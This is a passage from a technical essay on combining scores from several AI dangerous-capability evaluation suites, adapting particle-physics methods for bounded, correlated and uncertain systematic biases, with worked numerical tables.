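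*Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020) describes how to choose the weights that give the shortest interval, given the chance error and the worst-case bias. The three made-up suites in the quadrature example scored 52, 60 and 63, with allowances of 6, 3 and 9. If those allowances are treated as maxima, the usual weights, which are based on σ² + t², give an average of 57.8 ± 8.6. The weights that give the shortest interval leave out the third suite and change the average to 55.0 ± 8.1. The usual weights are preferable here, because reducing the margin by half a point doesn't justify discarding a suite over a guessed allowance.

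Maximum biases also add linearly within a suite. In the earlier nine-suite table, typical biases of 6, 4 and 3.5 points from the harness, grader and tasks combined in quadrature to 8 points. If those figures were maxima, they would add up to 13.5. In their bounded fits of the Higgs boson, Fichet and Moreau also add the two main theoretical errors for the dominant production process linearly. The prediction of the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, fell within either the 68% region or only the 95% region, depending on which treatment they used.

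### Limiting the biases jointly

An analyst may think it unrealistic for every bias to reach its limit together. Charles and colleagues describe an alternative that limits the combined size of the biases:

Σ (b_i / t_i)² ≤ 1.

With two suites, the permitted pairs of biases form an ellipse instead of a rectangle, so if one bias reaches its limit, the other must be zero. The largest possible bias of the weighted average is √(Σ w_i² t_i²), where w_i is the weight of suite i and t_i is the limit on its bias. The weighted limits therefore add in quadrature, even though no bias is random.

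With this version, an analyst can average the suites in stages without changing the answer, and can include correlations by stretching the ellipse. Linear addition can give a different answer when the analyst averages in stages, and Charles and colleagues found no satisfactory way to include correlations in its range.

The joint limit is hard to defend for capability estimates. For the nine equal suites, it limits the average's bias to 2.7 points and gives a 95% interval of ±4.3, narrower than the ±5.6 from treating the biases as independent random errors. The limit also becomes stricter as the number of suites grows. Nine independent biases of typical size t would make the sum in the formula about 9 on average, far above the limit of 1. Charles and colleagues regard this fixed limit as too liberal.

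Linear addition is the right choice for biases with a common cause. If all nine suites use the same weak harness, their harness biases can all reach their individual limits together. The joint limit would rule out this case, which the analyst needs to guard against.

### Ranges that barely overlap

Plain Rfit adds up the test statistics of all the suites instead of starting from an average, so the flat bottom of the total covers only values of θ that lie within every suite's range. The result can be far too precise when the ranges barely overlap.

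Suppose two suites each have σ = 1 and t = 8, and the first gives a score of 50. The table shows how the 95% interval changes with the second suite's score.

| Second score | Overlap of the two ranges | Plain Rfit | Linear addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 to 58 | 50 ± 9.4 | 50 ± 9.2 |
| 60 | 52 to 58 | 55 ± 5.0 | 55 ± 9.2 |
| 65 | 57 to 58 | 57.5 ± 2.5 | 57.5 ± 9.2 |
| 67 | None | 58.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 9.2 |

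The interval from plain Rfit shrinks as the suites disagree more. This is valid if both limits are certain, because θ must then lie in both ranges. But scores of 50 and 65 are consistent with the limits only if the first suite is about 7.5 points too low and the second about 7.5 points too high. A more likely explanation is that at least one limit is too small, in which case the narrow overlap doesn't show that θ is known precisely.

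Chance errors narrow the overlap further. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) notes that a lower limit taken as the highest of several noisy limits is too high on average. Likewise, an upper limit taken as the lowest of several is too low. If nine suites with σ = 3 and t = 8 share the same bias, their ranges would coincide without chance errors, and the overlap would be 16 points wide. Chance errors reduce it to about 7 points on average. Rfit's curved walls allow for some of this loss, but simply intersecting the nine ranges does not.

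Charles and colleagues illustrate how severe the problem can be by pooling ten estimates of the strong coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force between quarks. The estimates ranged from 0.1123 to 0.1224.

| Method | Average | 68% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Rfit | 0.1145 | 0.0002 |
| "Educated" Rfit | 0.1145 | 0.0007 |
| Quadrature | 0.1143 | 0.0010 |
| Linear addition | 0.1143 | 0.0020 |

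Plain Rfit's interval is a tenth as wide as the one from linear addition, although both methods treat the theoretical errors as bounded. Reviewers who instead based their uncertainty on the spread of the results got 0.1174 ± 0.0051. Their central value is 0.0029 higher than plain Rfit's, which is more than ten times plain Rfit's stated error.

When the inputs agree, plain Rfit can give a wider uncertainty than quadrature. For five consistent calculations of a quantity describing particles called kaons, Rfit gave ±0.0138 and quadrature gave ±0.0063. Rfit's stated precision therefore depends heavily on how closely the results happen to agree.

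The CKMfitter group's fix, "educated" Rfit, combines only the statistical errors and then adds the smallest theoretical allowance of any single input. The group reasons that pooling existing results should not produce a better theoretical accuracy than the best of them, and that less precise methods should not make the best result worse. The fix increased the error on the strong coupling constant from 0.0002 to 0.0007, which was still smaller than the error from quadrature.

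Using the smallest allowance is risky for AI evaluations. In the example with three suites, the average would get an allowance of 3 points but could be wrong by 4.9 points even if every limit were correct. The smallest allowance may also belong to the suite whose biases the analyst has studied least. Linear addition avoids both problems because it uses a weighted average of all the allowances.

Fichet and Moreau reach a similar position with their "bias principle". An ordinary fit can adjust the biases to reconcile conflicting measurements, and Rfit does this within its limits. Under the bias principle, the analyst fits θ separately for each permitted set of biases, without favoring sets that bring the measurements into better agreement. For a simple average, the full range of those fits gives linear addition. The allowance for the two suites that scored 50 and 65 then stays at 8 points.

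### Suites that can only understate

Many biases in dangerous-capability suites, such as those from weak elicitation, can only make a score too low. If several suites have only biases of this kind, then apart from chance error, each suite's score is a lower bound on θ, so θ is at least as high as the highest of their scores.

Averaging lower bounds makes little sense. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro average 50.7%, which is lower than the 55.4% it has already achieved under Claude Code. If θ is the most the model can do, its lower score under SEAL is no reason to reduce the estimate.

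Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build this idea into a model of AI testing. They order tests by the severity of the danger that each can detect, and take the highest level detected as the estimate. A test never detects a danger above the model's true level, so the estimate can only be too low. In the simplest case, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than d is

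exp(−r × d),

where r is the sensitivity of the tests. If r is 0.1 per point, the average shortfall is about 10 points, and the chance of missing by more than 20 is 14%. Adding a second, independent set of tests with the same sensitivity doubles r. The average shortfall falls to 5 points and the chance of missing by more than 20 falls to 2%. Extra suites therefore help more here than they do in an average, provided that they do not all fail to detect the same abilities because of a shared harness.

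The maximum rule fails if a suite can also overstate capability, because it will tend to select the suite with the most leaked answers or the most lenient grader. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, about twice the corrected one, is the kind of figure it would select. The analyst should check the highest results first and subtract an allowance for any upward bias that remains.

Chance causes a milder form of the same problem, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. If nine suites have the same long-run score and each has a σ of 3 points, the highest result will be about 4.5 points too high on average. A suite with few tasks is especially likely to score highest by chance.

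Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen's *Intersection Bounds* (2009) corrects each result for its own precision before taking the maximum. In a simple version of the method, the lower limit is

L = max(x_i − kσ_i).

For n suites with independent chance errors, a 95% limit needs the k that satisfies Φ(k)^n = 0.95. k is 1.645 for one suite, 2.12 for three and 2.53 for nine. Replacing 0.95 with 0.5 gives a central estimate that is no higher than the true lower bound at least half the time. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) calls such an estimate "half-median unbiased" and explains that no estimate can be unbiased in the ordinary sense in problems of this kind.

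Suppose three suites can only understate θ.

| Suite | Score | σ | Central estimate (k = 0.82) | 95% lower limit (k = 2.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 62 | 2 | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| E | 40 | 3 | 37.5 | 33.6 |
| F | 66 | 6 | 61.1 | 53.3 |

The uncorrected maximum is 66, from the noisiest suite. After the correction, the central estimate is 61.1 and the 95% lower limit is 57.8, which comes from suite D because its score is high and precise. Even the lower limit is above the plain average of the three scores, 56, because averaging treats suite E's low score as evidence that the model is weak.

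Lower bounds on θ can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but showing that it has not requires a maximum shortfall, the most by which a suite could understate θ. If suite D's score of 62 is at most 10 points too low, the 95% upper limit on θ is 62 + 10 + 1.645 × 2, or 75.3. The same 10-point maximum for suite E would imply that θ is below about 55, which contradicts suite D's score. That maximum is almost certainly too small for E, so the analyst should not use it to reduce the upper limit on θ. If the threshold is 70, these suites neither show that the model has crossed it nor rule that out. Treating the model as safe would require evidence that D's shortfall is less than about 5 points.

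## Treating the stated uncertainties as estimates of bias

Bounding requires a maximum for every bias, and for harness effects a credible maximum is often too large to be useful. Rough sizes are easier to find. An analyst may have good evidence that a weak harness lowers a model's score by something like 6 points but be unable to guarantee that the loss never reaches 15. Porter's procedure for averaging results in particle physics needs only a rough size for each bias, so the allowance t_i is an estimate of |b_i|, the size of suite i's bias. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the biases are distributed or their direction.

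### Steps and formulas

The analyst first gives each suite a weight,

w_i = [1/(σ_i² + t_i²)] / Σ_j [1/(σ_j² + t_j²)],

so that the weights add up to 1. The pooled estimate is θ̂ = Σ w_i x_i. Its statistical error comes from the same weights,

σ_avg = √(Σ w_i² σ_i²),

and so does the combined allowance,

t_avg = Σ w_i t_i.

The last formula follows from the error model, in which the bias of the average is Σ w_i b_i. If each t_i estimates the size of b_i, then Σ w_i t_i estimates the size of the average's bias. When every suite has an allowance of 8 points, the average also has an allowance of 8 points, however many suites there are.

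The three made-up suites from the quadrature example scored 52, 60 and 63, with bias allowances of 6, 3 and 9 points. Their weights are 0.328, 0.526 and 0.146, which gives a combined score of 57.8 ± 2.2 (statistical) ± 4.9 (bias). Quadrature gives the same central value and statistical error, but a bias error of 2.8.

Linear addition under bounding also gives 4.9, but there the allowances are maxima, so the biases can't move the average by more than 4.9 points. Here the allowances are estimates, so 4.9 is a rough figure for how far the biases have moved the average, and the real shift could be larger.

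Porter shows that the procedure and quadrature give exactly the same result when only one suite has an allowance, because there is no other bias to cancel it. They differ only in how they combine several biases. He suggests calculating both to see how much the result depends on whether the biases are independent. For the three suites, the two results are 2.8 and 4.9.

Porter admits that the choice of weights is partly arbitrary. Weights of 1/σ² would not be wrong, but they would make poorer use of the information. Schmelling points out that, outside Bayesian statistics, there is no well-defined way to combine statistical and systematic errors. Adding their squares at least gives a low weight to any result with a large error of either kind.

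Some biases grow with the true value. A harness that makes a model fail 15% of the tasks it could otherwise solve lowers the score by 12 points when θ is 80 but by only 3 when θ is 20. Suppose two suites give scores of 40 and 60, each with a σ of 3 and a bias allowance of 15%. If the analyst takes 15% of each score, the allowances are 6 and 9, the lower-scoring suite gets two-thirds of the weight only because its score is low, and the average is 46.7. Porter instead takes the percentage of the pooled estimate, then recalculates the weights and the estimate until they stop changing. Both suites then have an allowance of 7.5, and the pooled estimate is 50.

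### Biases with opposite signs

Adding the allowances is right when the biases have the same sign. If two suites err in opposite directions, their biases partly cancel, and the formula becomes

t_avg = |w₁t₁ − w₂t₂|.

For suites A and B alone, the weights are 0.385 and 0.615. The combined allowance is 4.2 points if their biases have the same sign and 0.5 points if the signs are opposite. The signs could be opposite if the same lenient grader marks both suites, but A counts successful attacks and B counts attacks that a defender blocks. The attacking model would then look too strong in A and too weak in B.

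Porter adds the allowances unless the analyst knows the signs of the errors. He reasons that similar measurements probably err in the same direction, and that nobody knows whether very different ones do. Adding by default will therefore sometimes overstate the uncertainty. Fichet and Moreau derive the same rules from their bias principle. Two errors add if they are independent or always move together, and subtract if one is always the opposite of the other. If A and B are opposite and C is independent of both, the total is |t_A − t_B| + t_C. They give no rule for partly correlated errors; such a rule would require defining precisely which combinations of errors are permitted.

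The scores can provide evidence about the signs of the biases. If the chance errors of suites A and B were negligible, the 8-point gap between their scores would be the difference between their biases. Biases of 6 and 3 points differ by only 3 points if they have the same sign, but by 9 if they have opposite signs, which is closer to the observed gap. Porter deliberately ignores this evidence, again to be cautious.

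### The two weight matrices

To allow for correlated chance errors, Porter writes the weights in matrix form. If M_ij is the covariance of the chance errors of suites i and j, the weight matrix W is the inverse of one of these two matrices:

- M_ij + t_i t_j for every pair of suites
- M_ij, with t_i² added only on the diagonal, where i = j

The weight of suite i is then Σ_j W_ij divided by the sum of all the entries in W.

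The first matrix includes the off-diagonal terms t_i t_j, which are correct if all the biases have the same sign. If two biases have opposite signs, their term needs a minus sign. An analyst who doesn't know the signs has no reason to prefer plus to minus, so Porter normally uses the second matrix. If the chance errors are independent, that matrix gives the simple weights above.

Including the off-diagonal terms can produce strange results even when the signs are known. If the biases of the three suites all run in the same direction, the weights become 0.81, 0.68 and −0.48. The estimate falls from 57.8 to 52.1, just above the lowest score, and the combined allowance shrinks to 2.5 points.

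Using the matrix means treating the guessed bias sizes as exact, here in the ratio 6:3:9. The earlier negative weights for fully correlated errors had the same problem. It is safer to keep the diagonal weights and use the signs only when combining the allowances.

### Averaging in stages

Quadrature gives the same answer whether the analyst averages all the suites together or in stages, but Porter's procedure does not. For averaging in stages to match averaging all together, the average of A and B would need a weight equal to the sum of their separate weights, which before scaling is 1/40 + 1/25, or 0.065. But the average of A and B has a statistical error of 2.6 and an allowance of 4.2, so its weight is 0.042.

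| Order of averaging | Estimate | Combined allowance |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| A and B, then C | 58.2 | 5.2 |
| B and C, then A | 57.0 | 5.0 |
| A and C, then B | 58.5 | 4.3 |

The differences are small compared with the allowance, but a 1.5-point change could move an estimate across a threshold. Porter advises going back to the original measurements whenever combining several results. An institute that publishes a pooled capability estimate should therefore also publish the score, σ and t of each suite, so that others can add new suites and recalculate the estimate from the original results instead of averaging new scores with the old average.

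### When the direction is known

Weak elicitation usually makes a score too low, so the true value is unlikely to fall in the lower half of a ± t range. If weak elicitation is the main source of bias in all three suites, every score is probably an underestimate, yet the combined estimate of 57.8 ± 4.9 still extends down to 52.9.

An analyst who knows the direction of the biases can treat the allowances as estimates of the shortfalls. The average then has an expected bias of −4.9 points, and correcting for it raises the estimate to 62.7, the top of the symmetric range.

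The shortfalls are still uncertain, and usually more so on one side. A harness that probably lowers a score by 6 points might lower it by as little as 2 or as much as 15. Charles and colleagues, who also treat biases as fixed unknowns, allow asymmetric ranges. They calculate the weights from the larger side of each range, then average the upper and lower sides separately.

The table applies this to the three suites, with made-up ranges for the shortfalls.

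| Suite | Score | Expected shortfall | Range of shortfall | Corrected score | θ could be lower by | θ could be higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 6 | 2 to 15 | 58 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 1 to 8 | 63 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 63 | 9 | 3 to 20 | 72 | 6 | 11 |

With allowances of 9, 5 and 11, the weights are 0.27, 0.56 and 0.18. The corrected estimate is 63.2, with a statistical error σ of 2.3. Remaining bias could put θ as much as 3.2 points lower or 7.1 points higher. If the ranges in the table are firm limits, the 95% range extends 1.645σ beyond each of these bounds and runs from 56.1 to 74.2.

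Without the correction, bounding gave 57.8 ± 8.6, or 49.2 to 66.4. If the decision threshold were 70, the model would be cleared under the uncorrected range but not under the corrected one.

If the estimated shortfalls all come from one comparison of harnesses, any error in that comparison affects all the corrections, which is a good reason to add the remaining uncertainties linearly. A suite may also have an upward bias, for example from leaked answers. The expected biases then add with their signs, so −6 from the harness and +2 from leaks give −4, but the uncertainties in the two figures don't cancel.

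### What range to report

Porter reports σ_avg and t_avg separately and gives no formula for a 95% range. He says he could not meaningfully test the procedure's coverage, because physicists don't agree on what a theoretical uncertainty means. To simulate repeated experiments, he would have had to decide how large the real biases are for a given t, and no rigorous rule exists for that. He relies instead on the procedure being conservative, and expects its intervals will "probably" contain the true value more often than the stated rate.

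That expectation is reasonable when the biases partly cancel, since the procedure assumes that they don't, but it can fail when the suites share a bias. Suppose the nine suites with a σ of 3 and a t of 8 all share one bias, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8. The procedure gives a statistical error of 1 and an allowance of 8. An analyst who treated the 8 as a maximum would report ±9.6 points as a 95% range, but this range would contain the true value only about 77% of the time, because the shared bias would often be larger than 8.

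If t is a typical size, a better range is

±1.96 × √(σ_avg² + t_avg²).

For the nine suites this is ±15.8 points. The formula comes from setting ρ = 1 for every pair of suites in the earlier formula for correlated biases, which makes the variance of the average bias (Σ w_i t_i)², or t_avg². Adding the allowances linearly is therefore equivalent to treating the biases as random but fully correlated, if the analyst keeps the diagonal weights. For the three suites without a correction for direction, the 95% range is ±10.5, compared with ±7.1 from quadrature.

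### A limit that grows with the confidence level

Charles and colleagues (2016) treat the bias as a fixed unknown within a range, to avoid giving it a probability distribution. This leaves open how wide the range should be. A limit of t looks too small if t is only the typical size of the bias. A limit of 3t is safer, but it makes even a 68% interval very wide.

Their adaptive method makes the limit on the bias depend on the confidence level. The bias may be as large as k × t, where k is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the level (1 for 68%, 1.96 for 95% and 3 for 99.7%). An analyst who demands more confidence has to allow for a larger bias as well as a larger chance error.

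The p-value comes from the formula for a fixed limit, with k × t in place of t. If d is the distance between θ and the score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution,

p = 1 − Φ((d − k(p)t)/σ) + Φ((−d − k(p)t)/σ), where k(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2).

Since p appears on both sides, the analyst has to solve the equation numerically. For a suite with σ = 3 and t = 8, a true value 20 points from the score has a p-value of about 0.057, so the 95% interval just includes it. The p-value would be 0.019 with quadrature and about 0.00003 with a fixed limit of 8 points.

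Finding an interval is easier, because the confidence level fixes k in advance. At 95%, the limit on the bias is 1.96 × 8, or 15.7 points, and the chance error adds 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 points, so the interval is ±20.6 points. For the same suite, the interval is ±9.4 points at 68% and ±32.3 at 99.7%, while combining the bias and chance error in quadrature gives ±8.5 and ±25.6.

The adaptive interval is usually somewhat wider than the one from quadrature. At high confidence its half-width approaches k(σ + t), compared with k√(σ² + t²) for quadrature, so it can be at most about 41% wider. The gap is largest when σ and t are equal, where Charles and colleagues found a difference of 40% at five standard deviations.

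The choice of method can change a scientific conclusion. The gap between the predicted and measured values of the muon's magnetic moment is 3.6 standard deviations with quadrature, 4.0 with a fixed limit, and 2.7 with the adaptive method. Only the last is below the 3 standard deviations that particle physicists conventionally require before they speak of evidence for a new effect.

### What adaptive coverage promises

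An adaptive interval guarantees its stated coverage only if the true bias is no larger than k × t. Charles and colleagues call this weaker property "adaptive coverage". If the true bias is twice t, the guarantee holds only at confidence levels of 95.45% and above, and if it is three times t, only at 99.73% and above.

At lower confidence levels, the interval may contain the true value far less often than stated. The analyst doesn't know the ratio of the true bias to t, and so doesn't know the confidence level at which the guarantee begins. The method also doesn't give the probability that the bias is within the limit.

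Charles and colleagues tested the methods by simulating many measurements with a known bias. In the results below, t is three times σ.

| True bias | Nominal coverage | Quadrature | Fixed limit of t | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 68.27% | 56.3% | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| t | 95.45% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 3t | 68.27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3t | 95.45% | 0.35% | 0% | 9.6% |
| 3t | 99.73% | 68.7% | 0.07% | 99.8% |

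When the allowance is right, all three methods work well at the 95.45% confidence level, and quadrature falls short only at 68.27%. When the true bias is three times the allowance, every method fails badly at 95.45%. At 99.73%, the adaptive method succeeds, quadrature misses about a third of the time, and the fixed limit almost always fails.

A calculation explains the last row. Suppose σ is 1 point, t is 3 and the true bias is +9, so the score is about 9 points too high. The 99.73% interval extends 5.8 points from the score with the fixed limit, 9.5 with quadrature and 11.8 with the adaptive limit. The fixed-limit interval contains the true value only if random error lowers the score by at least 3.2 points, which is more than three standard deviations. The quadrature interval contains it unless random error raises the score by more than half a point, and the adaptive interval contains it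 unless random error raises the score by more than 2.8 points.

The failures are less severe when chance errors are as large as the allowance, because the intervals are then wider relative to the bias. With t equal to σ and a true bias of 3t, nominal 95.45% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time with quadrature, 38% with the fixed limit and 75% with the adaptive limit.

Biases in AI evaluations are sometimes several times larger than expected. Yao and colleagues, for example, found that one model's score differed by 39 points between its best and worst harnesses. If a suite ran that model in the worst harness, with a σ of 3 and a t of 8, even the adaptive 99.7% interval of ±32.3 would contain the model's score in the best harness only about 1% of the time. The adaptive method partly protects against too small an allowance, but it can't replace checking that the harness works with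 the model.

The adaptive method also protects only at high confidence levels. If the true bias is 3t, it gives little help to a developer who decides from 95% ranges. For protection, the developer would have to use the 99.7% range, which would make many more models impossible to clear.

### Five calculations of one quantity

Charles and colleagues also compared the methods on published results for the kaon bag parameter, which physicists need in order to predict how neutral kaons turn into their antiparticles. Five groups had calculated it by simulating the strong nuclear force, with results from 0.532 to 0.564. Most of the uncertainty they stated was theoretical. For this illustration, Charles and colleagues ignored any correlations between the groups' results.

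| Method | Average | One-sigma error | Five-sigma error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrature | 0.5577 | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Plain Rfit | 0.5562 | 0.0138 | 0.0619 |
| "Educated" Rfit | 0.5562 | 0.0120 | 0.0198 |
| Linear addition, fixed limit | 0.5577 | 0.0193 | 0.0360 |
| Adaptive, joint limit | 0.5577 | 0.0068 | 0.0436 |

The averages barely differ, but the one-sigma errors differ by a factor of three. The ranking of the methods by error also changes with the confidence level. At one sigma, linear addition with a fixed limit has the largest error, and the adaptive method's error is only slightly larger than quadrature's. At five sigma, plain Rfit has the largest error and the adaptive method has the second largest.

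This happens because only the adaptive method's allowance grows with the confidence level. Linear addition gives a statistical error of 0.0038 and an allowance that stays at 0.0176 at every confidence level. The adaptive method has the same statistical error, and its allowance starts at only 0.0050 but reaches 0.0250 at five sigma.

The adaptive allowance starts so low because Charles and colleagues use the joint limit on the biases, which combines the allowances in quadrature. They rejected combining the adaptive limit with linear addition as far too conservative. For the kaon parameter, that combination would give a five-sigma error of about 0.107, more than three times the whole spread of the five results.

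The choice between joint limits and linear addition matters more for AI evaluations, where shared biases are common. Stretching the joint limit to include correlations gives

t_avg = √(Σ_ij w_i w_j ρ_ij t_i t_j).

This is the linear sum that Porter uses if ρ is 1 for every pair, and the quadrature sum if ρ is 0 for every pair of different suites. An analyst can therefore use the correlations from the earlier comparison of suites and then apply either the adaptive limit or the ordinary 1.96 multiplier.

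The table does this for the nine suites with a typical bias of 8 points. The middle row uses the earlier example in which the suites share a harness, have partly similar graders and use unrelated tasks.

| Relation between the biases | t_avg | 95% range, random errors | 95% range, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7 | ±5.6 | ±6.9 |
| Shared harness, similar graders | 6.7 | ±13.3 | ±14.8 |
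| Fully shared | 8.0 | ±15.8 | ±17.3 |

Moving from random errors to the adaptive limit adds about 1.5 points to the range in each row, while moving from independent to fully shared biases adds about 10 points. An analyst with limited time should therefore investigate what the suites have in common rather than deliberate between random errors and the adaptive limit.

Physicists have had little practical experience with the adaptive method. Charles and colleagues called it promising for problems like their own, but the CKMfitter group's *2023 update of the extraction of the CKM matrix elements* (2024) still uses Rfit and refers readers elsewhere for the alternatives. A fit in *Feebly Interacting Particles* (2025) also uses Rfit. For capability estimates, the ordinary multiplier with a correlated t_avg is easier to explain than the adaptive method and gives nearly the same range at 95% confidence.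 The adaptive method is more useful when a decision requires 99.7% confidence and the analyst suspects that some allowances are too small.

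## When the suites disagree, and when they agree

In all three treatments, the analyst chooses the allowances for bias before comparing the scores, and can then partly check those choices against the scores. If two suites' scores differ by more than chance can explain, their biases must differ. But comparing scores can't reveal a bias that all the suites share, because it cancels out.

### Testing for consistency

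The usual measure of disagreement is

χ² = Σ (x_i − θ̂)² / s_i²,

where θ̂ is the weighted average and s_i is the error that the analyst assigns to suite i. If the errors are independent, normal and the right size, χ² averages n − 1 for n suites.

χ² is worth calculating twice, first with only the statistical errors σ_i, to test whether chance could explain the disagreement, and then with √(σ_i² + t_i²), to test whether the allowances are large enough to cover the rest. For the three made-up suites that scored 52, 60 and 63, the first test gives a χ² of 10.4. About 2 is normal, and chance alone would produce a value this high only 0.5% of the time. The second test gives 1.3. The suites' biases therefore differ, but by no more than expected from the allowances of 6, 3 and 9 points.

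The second test is only a rough guide. Porter points out that nobody knows how χ² should be distributed when part of each error is an estimate of bias. The test also has little power with few suites. Suppose each suite has a σ of 3 points and an allowance of 8 for bias, but the biases are independent and typically 16 points. A test at the 5% level would detect that the allowances are too small 83% of the time with nine suites but only 44% of the time with three.

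### Suites that agree too well

A χ² far below n − 1 also needs an explanation. If the biases of the nine suites with a σ of 3 and a t of 8 were independent, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, χ² is about 1 instead of the expected 8. With independent biases, a value that low would occur by chance only about once in 600 times.

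One explanation is that the allowances are too large. The biases may really be close to zero, in which case the average has an error of about 1 point. Another is that the suites share a bias, in which case the average could easily be 8 points off. The scores fit both explanations equally well. If every pair of suites has the same bias correlation ρ, the expected value is

χ² ≈ (n − 1) × (σ² + (1 − ρ)t²) / (σ² + t²).

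For the nine suites, this gives 8 when ρ is 0, 3.4 when ρ is 0.66 (the figure for suites with a common harness and similar graders), and 1 when ρ is 1.

The analyst has to choose between the explanations by looking at what the suites have in common. If nine teams used different harnesses, graders and tasks, close agreement is a good reason to reduce the allowances for those sources of bias. If they all used the same harness, their agreement is no evidence about the harness row of the bias table. Even unrelated teams may all have stopped short of full elicitation, and testers who know an earlier figure may stop looking for faults once their own result matches it.

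Agreement between only two suites is weak evidence even if their biases are independent. With the same σ and t, their estimates would be within 3 points of each other about 20% of the time.

### The scale factor

When results disagree too much, particle physicists usually widen the error. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle properties, accepts an average as it stands if χ² is no more than n − 1 and the data have no known problems. If χ² is somewhat larger, the group multiplies the error of the average by

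S = √(χ² / (n − 1)).

The group reasons that at least one experiment has probably understated its error. It doesn't know which, so it assumes that they all understated their errors by the same factor. Multiplying every error by S brings χ² down to n − 1 and leaves the average unchanged. A reader who disagrees can divide the published error by S to recover the original.

Imprecise measurements can lower S, because they increase n without adding much evidence of conflict. When the errors vary widely, the group therefore calculates S using only measurements with errors below 3√n times the unscaled error of the average.

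Porter applies the same factor to σ_avg and t_avg, because the fault could lie in either. Suppose the five suites that scored 48, 55, 57, 61 and 69 each have a σ of 3 and a t of 4, for a total error of 5. Their χ² is 9.6, so S is √(9.6/4), or 1.55. The average stays at 58, but Porter's statistical error rises from 1.3 to 2.1 points and his bias allowance from 4.0 to 6.2. With quadrature, the combined error rises from 2.2 to 3.5.

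Random-effects pooling also gave 3.5 for these scores, which is not a coincidence. When all the suites have the same total error, the scaled quadrature error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, so it doesn't depend on the errors the analyst stated. For two equally precise suites, the scaled error is always half the gap between their scores.

S often exceeds 1 by chance. With five suites whose errors are independent, normal and correctly stated, χ² exceeds 4, and so S exceeds 1, about 41% of the time. The unnecessary widening is usually small, and for a safety decision it is less harmful than an interval that is too narrow.

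### Where the scale factor fails

A shared bias does not change the scale factor, S. In the earlier case of nine suites with the same 8-point bias, the scores vary only as much as their statistical errors predict. S therefore stays close to 1 even if the analyst has left out the allowances, and the range stays far too narrow.

The result also depends on the order of averaging. The table shows four suites that scored 50, 51, 70 and 71, each with a total error of 5 points. The average is 60.5 in every case.

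| Order of averaging | Scale factors | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 50 with 51 and 70 with 71, then the two averages | 1 and 1, then 4 | 10.0 |
| 50 with 70 and 51 with 71, then the two averages | 2.8 and 2.8, then 1 | 7.1 |

Physicists sometimes average in groups. *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results* (Costello and Watts, 2023) describes how the Particle Data Group calculated a world average for the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The group calculated a separate scale factor for each collider, so a disagreement between colliders would not have widened the error. An analyst pooling capability estimates should instead calculate the scale factor S once, from the original suites.

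Widening the error bar can also hide a real discrepancy. The average of 60.5 is about 10 points from every score in the table. If two of the suites used one harness and two used another, the important finding is that the harness changes the result by 20 points, and a reader who sees only "60.5 ± 5.8" will miss it. The two pairs of suites may even be measuring different things.

The Particle Data Group has some safeguards against this. For many conflicting sets of data, it prints a plot showing whether the results fall into separate clusters. If χ² is very large, it may publish no average, or make an educated guess at the error instead of using the scale factor S. According to a post on Science 2.0, the group sometimes broke this policy by using S even where χ² was far too large.

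### Allowances that are themselves uncertain

Because S multiplies every error by the same number, an outlier with a small stated error keeps all its influence on the average. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) deals with this by treating each allowance as an estimate that could be wrong, a method physicists call "errors on errors".

The method starts from the ordinary fit, which chooses θ and the biases b_i to minimise

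Σ [(x_i − θ − b_i)² / σ_i² + b_i² / t_i²].

The last term penalises large assumed biases. A bias equal to the allowance adds 1 to the sum, and a bias of five times the allowance adds 25. Minimising the sum gives the same average as adding σ and t in quadrature.

Cowan then gives each allowance a relative uncertainty r. An r of 0.5 means that t could easily be wrong by half. The fit can now adjust the variance of the bias as well as the bias itself. For a given b, the best-fitting variance is

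(t² + 2r²b²) / (1 + 2r²),

so a large bias is partly taken as a sign that the allowance was too small. Substituting this variance changes the penalty from b²/t² to

(1 + 1/(2r²)) × ln(1 + 2r²b²/t²).

The logarithm grows much more slowly than the square, as the table shows.

| Size of bias | Ordinary penalty | Penalty, r = 0.2 | Penalty, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2t | 4 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
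| 3t | 9 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 5t | 25 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

This is equivalent to replacing the normal distribution for the bias with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. It has 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom, which is 12.5 when r = 0.2 and 2 when r = 0.5. The equivalence depends on Cowan's assumption that estimates of the variance follow a gamma distribution. He chose this assumption partly because it keeps the formulas simple, and he does not present it as exact.

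The analyst still has to supply r. An allowance with uncertainty r is as reliable as a standard deviation estimated from 1 + 1/(2r²) independent observations. An r of 0.5 corresponds to three observations, and an r of 0.71 corresponds to two, as when an error is estimated from the difference between two methods. Many allowances for AI suites are estimated this way, including any harness allowance that comes from one comparison of two harnesses.

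*Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2025), a set of lecture slides, includes an example that shows the effect on an outlier. Five measurements of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, each with a statistical error of 1 and a systematic error of 1, have an average of 10. Changing the middle measurement to 20 raises the ordinary average to 12.0 but leaves its error unchanged. With an r of 0.2 for every measurement, the outlier raises the average only to 10.75, and the half-width of the 68% interval grows from 0.65 to 0.78.

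Enlarging all the systematic errors would not have the same effect, because the average would still be 12.0 and the width of the interval would still not depend on how well the measurements agreed.

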